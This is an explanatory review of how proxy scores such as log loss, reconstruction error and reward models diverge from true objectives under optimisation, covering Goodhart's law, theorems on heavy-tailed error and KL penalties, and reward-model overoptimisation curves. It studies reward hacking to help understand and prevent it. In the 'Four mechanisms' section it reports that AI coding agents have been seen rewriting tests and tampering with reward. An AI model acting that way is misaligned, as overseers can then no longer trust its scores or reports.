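# When a fidelity score and the true objective separate under optimisation

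## Proxies, true objectives and how they separate

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable score that developers use in place of what they want from a model. Training requires a number that a computer can calculate millions of times, but people mostly want things that don't come as numbers, such as a helpful answer, a scan image that still shows the tumour, or a filter that stops dangerous messages. Developers therefore choose a score that tends to rise as the model improves, and train the model to raise it. Sometimes the score keeps rising after the model has stopped improving, or while it gets worse.

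The *true objective* is what the people who build or use a model want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *fidelity proxy* scores how closely an output matches a target, which may be an input the model has to rebuild, a human label, or another model's answer. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard developers select or train for a high proxy score. Picking the best of ten thousand answers applies far more pressure than picking the better of two. *Divergence* occurs when further gains on the proxy bring no gain, or a loss, on the true objective.

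Fidelity proxies can diverge from the true objective, even though a perfect match with the right target would give people exactly what they asked for. Trained models don't reach a perfect match, and a score that totals the mismatches doesn't show which ones matter.

Divergence is most worrying in a *safety-relevant model*, meaning one whose output people rely on to prevent harm. Examples include content filters, medical diagnostic systems, tools that read another model's internals, and reward models. Developers train reward models on human or AI judgements to score another model's outputs, and that other model then learns to produce whatever scores well. The definition depends on how a model is used, so the same network qualifies when it reads chest X-rays but not when it sorts holiday photographs.

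Developers can't detect divergence by watching the proxy alone, because the proxy looks fine throughout. They need a *reference measure*, a more expensive and more trusted measure of the true objective that they keep out of training and use to check the proxy. For example, a biopsy can serve as the reference for a model that reads scans, and a panel of careful reviewers can serve as the reference for a content filter. A reference measure still only approximates the true objective, and it may lose its advantage over the proxy once someone trains on it.

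### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the British economist Charles Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, studied whether the quantity of money predicted movements in output and prices. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that the relationship looked quite stable at first but broke down within a few years. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Although people cite the sentence as a law, Goodhart has since described it as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

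The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell had come to a similar view of social statistics in a 1976 paper, later reprinted (Campbell, 2011). Campbell's law holds that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Campbell's example is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where departments were under pressure to raise it, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher whom Campbell cites believed that many of these confessions were false. So the clearance rate improved while the quality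 of justice got worse, and Goodhart's statement does not cover this harm to the activity being measured.

Machine-learning researchers have several names for this problem. *Goodhart's law* is the general one. *Reward hacking* usually refers to a model exploiting flaws in its reward signal, and *reward overoptimisation* to training that raises a reward score past the point where quality rises with it. These terms overlap, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats them and a few others as synonyms or closely related. The survey defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective.

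### Ten messages and two filters

An invented example shows how an ordinary training score can fail that test. Developers train a filter to sort messages into harmless and dangerous by lowering its *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the filter gave to the correct class, averaged over all the messages. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident wrong one adds a lot.

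| | Probability given to the correct class | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 on all ten messages | 100% | 0.511 |
| Model B | 0.99 on nine, 0.01 on the tenth | 90% | 0.470 |

With two classes, any probability above 0.5 for the correct class produces a correct decision, so Model A sorts all ten messages correctly. Its loss on each message is −ln 0.6, or 0.511. Model B's loss is only 0.010 on each of its nine near-certain correct answers and 4.605 on its one mistake, for an average of 0.470. Model B therefore has the better (lower) average loss, even though it misclassifies one message. If that message was the only dangerous one of the ten, Model B failed to block the only message the filter was meant to stop.

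Log loss does penalise confident mistakes. If Model B had given the tenth message a probability of 0.001, its loss would have been 0.700 and Model A would have ranked first. Model A's perfect record is also fragile, since 0.6 is close to 0.5 and slightly different messages could push it below that. Accuracy is also only a proxy. It would have ranked the right model first here, but like log loss, it gives a dangerous message the same weight as a harmless one.

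### Reconstruction error and the fraction of variance explained

Some fidelity proxies measure how closely a reconstruction matches the original. The original may be an image or an *activation*, the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input position, such as a word in a sentence. Some tools for reading a network's internals convert an activation into a simpler form and then reconstruct it from that form. Their developers judge them by how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

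The usual *reconstruction error* is the sum of the squared differences between copy and original. Since its size depends on the scale of the numbers, researchers often convert it into the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A tool scores 1 if it is a perfect copy, 0 if it does only as well as guessing the average, and below 0 if it does worse.

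Suppose a network's average activation is (1, 1, 1) and one of its activations is (7, 3, 4). Guessing the average misses by 6, 2 and 3, for a total squared error of 36 + 4 + 9 = 49. If Tool P returns (7, 1, 4), it misses only the middle number, by 2, so its squared error is 4 and its FVE is 1 − 4/49, or about 0.92. If Tool Q returns (5, 3, 4), it misses only the first number, also by 2, so its FVE is the same.

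The two copies have identical scores but are not equally useful. Tool P has set the middle number to its average, which removes any information it held about this particular input. If the middle number marked dangerous requests, Tool P would have erased the mark, while Tool Q would have kept it intact. In practice, researchers sum both errors over a large set of activations before dividing, which makes the problem worse for rare signals, because a signal that appears in one activation out of a million barely affects the total.

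### A poor proxy, a spoiled proxy and an outdated one

A score can mislead for quite different reasons, and they call for different evidence.

The proxy may have been poor from the start. If one message in a thousand on a platform is dangerous and a developer judges filters by accuracy, a filter that lets everything through scores 99.9%. This fault exists before any training, and comparing accuracy with a reference measure would reveal it immediately.

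A proxy can also be good until somebody optimises it. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that such tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lose this value once the score becomes the goal. Wang and colleagues describe something similar in language models. Early in training, higher rewards go with better answers. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards kinds of answer that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features decide the score.

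A proxy may also fail on new data, even if nobody has optimised against it. A filter that did well on last year's messages may do badly when the platform opens in another country. The general reason is that a finite set of training examples specifies the objective on only part of the space of possible inputs, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), benchmarks have the same limit, because they are fixed samples and a high score on one cannot show how a model will perform once the inputs shift.

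Failure under optimisation is easy to confuse with failure on new data, because hard optimisation also leads a model to produce outputs that the proxy never covered. If the proxy and the reference measure diverge as training goes on, while the test inputs stay the same, the likely cause is the optimisation. A divergence that appears when the inputs change but the model does not is more likely to come from the data. Overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on fresh ones, involves both kinds of failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), regard it as an instance of Goodhart's law.

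### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, consider someone who cannot observe their goal and so accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can spoil a proxy, and these often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy score selects for lucky errors as well as real quality. *New paper* (2018), a summary of the classification on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism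 as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can be fairly mild. If goal and error both follow bell curves of equal spread, an option that scores 4 points above average on the proxy can be expected to score 2 points above average on the goal. Since a higher proxy score still means a higher expected goal score, this falls short of divergence as defined above. Errors with a different distribution can do more damage.

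*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the true objective no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who estimates storm damage from the gauge will do well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation, and warns that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

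*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better, because length never caused the quality.

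*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a prediction formula that a statistician fits to honest past records and then applies to people who know the formula and can alter their own entries at a cost. In their simplest case, where the cost grows with the square of the alteration, an entry with weight β and cost factor c inflates the prediction by β²/c. Doubling the weight on an entry quadruples the inflation, so the entries that mattered most in the honest data attract the most falsification.

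The adversary can also be the model in training. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside, assuming that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. That assumption soon became outdated. By 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with the reward among the typical patterns in AI agents that write code and use tools.

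### Getting hold of the true objective

To show that a proxy and a true objective have separated, a researcher needs some way to assess the true objective, and the choice of method limits what a study can show. Some researchers run a simulation, define one score as the true objective, and train against an imperfect copy of it. They can then measure the true objective exactly, but only within the simulation. Others plant known features in test material and check whether a method recovers them, though the planted features may be tidier than any in a real model. Studies that use an independent check, such as clinicians reading the same images, work with real material, but the check has errors of its own and cost usually keeps the studies small. Observing outcomes after release comes closest to measuring the harm people want to prevent, but it also makes the cause hardest to establish, because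 the model, its users and the data all change at the same time.

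## Theory: when optimising a proxy must fail and when it is safe

Several theorems state when optimising a proxy must eventually fail, and a few state when it is safe. Many of them start from the same equation:

proxy score = true value + error

The scores apply to a population of candidates, such as all the answers a language model might give to a question. Optimising means keeping only the candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's account.

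The mildest case is a regressional failure in which true value and error are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. A candidate with proxy score m then has an expected true value of m/(1 + r), where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. With r = 0.25, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4. As the selection threshold rises, the proxy overestimates the selected candidates' true value by a larger amount on average, but their average true value also rises.

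### A rare but large error

Normally distributed errors do little damage because very large ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that the proxy equals the true value, except that a random one in 1,000 candidates gets 10 extra points. True values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.95, so the proxy looks excellent. The table compares it with a proxy whose errors are normally distributed with the same variance, which gives it the same correlation.

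| Proxy threshold | Selected candidates with 10 extra points | Mean true value, rare large error | Mean true value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 | 3.86 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 4.73 |

Among a million candidates, about 1,000 have the extra points, and nearly all of those pass every threshold in the table. The number of ordinary candidates that pass falls from about 158,000 at threshold 1 to 1,350 at threshold 3 and 32 at threshold 4. Above threshold 5, almost every remaining candidate has the extra points. Since these points were assigned at random, the candidates that have them have a mean true value of 0, the population average. The best threshold is about 2.45, which keeps the top 0.8% of candidates. The correlation is the same for both proxies, so it can't be used to find this threshold.

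At still higher thresholds the true value recovers. No error exceeds 10 points, so a candidate needs a clearly positive true value to score much above 10, and the mean true value among candidates scoring above 12 rises back to 2.37. This proxy would therefore count as harmless under a theorem about unlimited selection. Most of the theorems below concern unlimited selection, so they can miss failures at the thresholds people use.

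### Heavy tails, and the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws have heavy tails and normal distributions do not. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how different tails affect selection when the error is independent of the true value.

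They first let the true value lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the error follows an exponential distribution, which is on the borderline between light-tailed and heavy-tailed, the mean true value of the selected candidates rises as selection becomes stricter and then levels off. Further selection is then useless but harmless, which they call *weak* Goodhart. If the error follows a power law, the mean true value rises and then drops sharply back towards 0.5, the average without any selection. On the way down, proxy and true value are negatively correlated among the selected candidates, which they call *strong* Goodhart. This happens because a candidate with a lower true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and with a power law, the larger the error needed, the further above the threshold the candidate's score tends to be.

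A heavy tail in the true value has the opposite effect. When both quantities follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb for errors with thicker tails than the normal distribution. If ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true value, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. This rough guide can be much too strict. In the example with the rare large error, the limit is the top 32%, but the true value keeps improving until the top 0.8%. In one of their own cases, where both quantities follow power laws, harm appears only when selection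 reaches about one candidate in four million.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefines these labels by what happens to the expected true value under extreme selection. In a *benign* case, the correlation between the proxy and the true value falls to zero among the selected candidates, but the true value still rises to its maximum, as it does with normal errors. A case is *weak* if the true value stays below its maximum, and *strong* only if it falls to its minimum. By this standard, the power-law case that the 2024 paper called strong is weak, since selection ends up no worse than picking at random.

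### Why a KL penalty may not help

Training a language model against a reward model built from human judgements is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar outputs, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures, in units called nats, how far the new output distribution P has moved from the original distribution Q:

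KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail completely. If the rewards of the starting model's outputs have a heavy tail, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some model exceeds that reward while staying within that divergence from the starting model.

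The proof constructs such a model by making extremely high-reward outputs slightly more common. Suppose the starting model has a probability of 1/t³ of producing an output with a reward above t, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new model that exceeds 1,000 once in 100 outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A model that instead exceeds 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs also gains at least 10 points, but its divergence is only about 0.002 nats. The divergence falls because the new model needs fewer high-reward outputs as their rewards get more extreme, and with a heavy tail, their original probability doesn't shrink fast enough to offset this. If rewards are normally distributed, that probability does shrink fast enough, and the divergence rises.

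If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, the average true value hardly changes, because a very small KL divergence can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed quantity. The model then gets an enormous reward but is essentially no better than the one the developers started with. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The same paper also shows that if true value and error are independent, both have light tails and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. The best model under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). Since the reward is the sum of true value and error, this factor is the product of one part for each. Because the two are independent, the first part favours better outputs regardless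 of the second.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selection above a threshold, so the pattern is not specific to the KL penalty. When two independent quantities have a very large sum, usually only one of them is extreme, and it is more likely to be the one with the heavier tail. If the error has the heavier tail, the mean true value falls back to the population average.

The negative theorem proves that the penalty allows some bad models, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might still improve the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence fixed, because the reward can then keep growing without limit while the true value is bounded. In their toy model, a language model can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large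 that error is. Once errors supply most of the reward, the model loses less reward by lowering quality than by exploiting errors less often. A penalty based on chi-squared divergence has a guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward.

### Whether the assumptions hold for trained models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal, though the result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that would push Starling's score as high as possible. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of outputs would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03,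 whereas the theorem requires enormous gains from very little divergence.

This is decent evidence that those two reward models had no heavy tail in the range the tests covered, but sampling cannot rule out rarer errors. Suppose the 10 extra points in the earlier example went to one candidate in a million instead of one in 1,000. A sample of 16,000 would then miss every such candidate about 98% of the time, yet they would still make up about 78% of the candidates scoring above 5. Reward models with 7 billion parameters are also small by current standards, and an optimiser may search much harder than these tests did.

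Independence is harder to defend, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that strong optimisation against a reward model lowers the true reward, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also acknowledge that the reward models in those earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

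An unbiased proxy can still fail under optimisation. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, outputs with true values between −1 and 1 get noisy scores, and all other outputs get exact scores. The noise is normally distributed and averages zero at every true value. Very high scores come almost entirely from the noisily scored outputs, because noise produces such scores far more often than high true value does. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the mean true value as scores increase. With the stated distributions the limit should be 1, because outputs with true values near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. With either limit, the mean true value stops rising.

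Other kinds of dependence between true value and error have very different effects. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selection stays benign whatever their correlation. They also construct a strong case from a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true value is small. In that case, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so thicker tails are not always worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the most extreme outcome by giving the error a thicker tail at lower true values, while keeping its mean at zero and its variance constant. The expected true value of the selected candidates then falls without limit.

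Heavy tails may also appear only after a system is released. A recommendation system changes what its users want, which in turn changes the data it receives. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such feedback loops produce power laws. In their simulation, the proxy underestimates how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. Its correlation with the true objective across candidate algorithms was 0.8. Of the 100,000 algorithms they drew, the best scored 56,539 on the true objective, while the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on it. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

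*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes much further, arguing that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because human preferences leave so many things unspecified that the error has many ways to grow. Nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or calculate in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. The paper therefore calls for limiting optimisation, for instance by stopping training early. The argument that the harm can't be calculated in advance is convincing, but the claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default is weaker. The paper concedes that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy.

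Developers can prevent the catastrophic failure described by Kwa and colleagues by capping the reward, so that no output can earn an enormous score. A cap doesn't prevent the failure in the threshold example, where no error exceeded 10, and it can create a new problem when real outcomes have heavy tails. Capped rewards would, for example, give a trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

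### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies accurately measure part of what people value and ignore the rest, and an error term describes such proxies poorly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the state of the world has several features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and an optimiser raises it as far as resources allow.

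One of their examples is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the features, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, no feature can fall below 0, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the optimiser trades the last two features evenly for the first two, the scores change as follows.

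| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimiser could still increase the proxy by slightly reducing one of those features and using the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts, so it would not have settled.

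A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, it requires that no change to the world can continue endlessly in any direction without making the world infeasible or unacceptable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The proof takes the state with the highest proxy score among those whose true value is at least some level u. Sacrificing a bit more of the omitted feature raises the proxy above that score, so the true value must then be below u.

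Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, people value happiness plus beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and neither can go below zero. Maximising happiness yields a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each but a slight gain for one that starts with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true objective with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

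Neth proposes two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce a best state, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance is sufficient for this result but not necessary. The recommendation system above ends up worse than it started without meeting the condition, because a state with no diversity and about 5.8 of everything else would have a true value of 17.3, more than the initial 16.

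Neth's paper criticises decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function that captures everything people value is too complex to write down, so any function simple enough to write down is a proxy, and maximising it will eventually fail. Consistent preferences can still be terrible, so the fact that anyone who has them automatically maximises some utility function doesn't answer this objection.

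Two remedies work within the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser leaves the omitted features unchanged, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. They also show that people can keep making progress by regularly changing which features the proxy counts, provided that the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. Neth points out that the second remedy requires knowing how much each feature matters at each moment, and someone who knew that would have little need for a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, which a reference measure can show, but the loss has already begun by the time anyone stops.

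These results all describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon the proxy starts to fail. They also assume that the proxy ignores some features completely. Reconstruction error gives every component of an activation some weight, so it fits this assumption only when the true objective includes something besides reconstruction, such as an explanation people can understand.

### Unhackable proxies

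In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe to optimise, however the optimiser behaves. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies where one earns more proxy reward and the other earns more true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

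Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, rewarding them equally never reverses a comparison. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards do reverse one, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

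This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, when every room is truly worth 1 point. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

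The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two such sums rank policies identically, a policy that can vary freely can change in a way that raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because these can still vary a little in every direction. With a finite list of policies, the theorem doesn't apply, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

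The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or the optimiser would never come across either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more lenient definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, hacking means that the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose that under the reference policy the robot cleans each room on a random one day in four, or 0.75 rooms a day on average. By this standard, rewarding only the attic is harmless, because the robot will clean at least one room every day.

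Almost any learned reward is hackable in the strict sense, so knowing that a particular one is hackable does little to help predict the effects of training on it. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release.

### Losses that guarantee few errors

Ordinary classifiers have the strongest positive result. Developers want a low error rate, but it is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps as a model's predictions cross the decision boundary. They therefore minimise a smooth *surrogate loss*, such as the log loss from the example of the two filters. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, derived a general relationship between the two. In the form that *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) gives,

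ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where "excess" means the gap to the best that any classifier could achieve, and the function ψ depends on the loss.

The guarantee requires a *classification-calibrated* loss, one for which choosing the less likely class always gives a higher average loss than the best prediction. Suppose that 70% of messages with a certain wording are dangerous. A filter achieves the lowest average log loss on them, 0.611, by giving a 0.7 probability of danger. A filter that calls them harmless must give a probability of 0.5 or less, so its average loss is at least 0.693. Each such mistake therefore adds at least 0.082 to the average loss on that message, so a filter whose excess loss is close to zero can't make many of them. For calibrated losses, *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that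 ψ approaches zero only when the excess error rate does. Log loss qualifies, according to *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023), because its curve is convex and slopes downwards at the decision boundary.

The bound is consistent with the results for the two filters, where Model B had the lower log loss but the higher error rate, because it is informative only when the loss is close to the best possible. If the correct class is never in doubt, the best possible loss is zero and every misclassified message adds at least 0.693. Model B's loss of 0.470 therefore implies only that its error rate is below 68%, and Model A's loss of 0.511 implies only that its error rate is below 74%, so either model could be the more accurate one.

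The bound holds for any classifier, but developers can bring the loss close to the lowest possible only if their class of models contains a near-optimal classifier. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) points out that when the class leaves out the best possible classifier, there are no comparably neat bounds on how far a model's error rate lies above the lowest in its class. If Models A and B were the only filters available, minimising log loss would select B, and no amount of data would correct that. Large neural networks can get closer to the best possible classifier than simple models can, but training still has to find a good classifier, and the training data have to resemble later messages.

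A filter with a low error rate can also miss rare dangerous messages. A log loss of 0.01 limits errors to 1.4% of messages, so if only one message in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter could still miss them all. To guarantee that it blocks at least one, developers would have to get the loss below about 0.0007 or give dangerous messages more weight. Some fidelity proxies lack even this kind of guarantee. In image reconstruction, for instance, lowering the average error beyond a certain point makes images look less natural.

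### Proxy data alongside expert data

A proxy can also be useful without being the final target. In fields such as medicine and law, developers often have a lot of cheap feedback and a little from experts. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the cheap feedback provably reduces the amount of expert data needed.

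Zhu and colleagues' conditions compare how an expert and a proxy would respond to the same cases. Cases that get similar responses from the proxy must also get similar responses from the expert, and every response the expert would give must be one that the proxy gives to some case. A small set of numbers must also be enough to describe the range of responses (a low-dimensional parameterisation). A model can then learn from the proxy data which cases belong together, and needs the expert data only to learn the right response for each group.

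A proxy can meet the first two conditions even if it is wrong about every patient. For example, if a doctor gives drug A to one group of patients and drug B to another, and the proxy always recommends the opposite drug, a few expert examples would be enough to reveal the swap. A proxy that recommends drug A to everyone is right about the whole first group but fails both conditions. Its recommendations contain no information about which patients need drug B, so collecting more of them would not help.

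## Simulations in which the true reward is known

A researcher who cannot measure the true objective can choose a reward function and treat it as the true one (the *gold reward*). The researcher then makes a proxy, either by training a model on the gold reward's outputs or by writing a simpler score by hand. A policy, which may be a language model, learns from the proxy alone. The researcher records both scores throughout training, so any divergence is visible as soon as it starts.

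### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It scored pairs of answers from a language model, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. They kept back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

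They optimised against these proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. With enough optimisation of either kind, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward:

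Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The starting model's average reward is set to 0. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gains.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first formula gives these values:

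| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The curve is quite flat around the peak. Choosing from 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain, and going past the peak to 1,000 answers loses only 5% of it.

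Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. It describes a slower decline than the best-of-n formula, with the gold reward returning to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak's distance from the starting model.

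The rise and fall also appears in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, but that a quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, has a similar error. The evidence for a peak is therefore better than the evidence for either exact formula.

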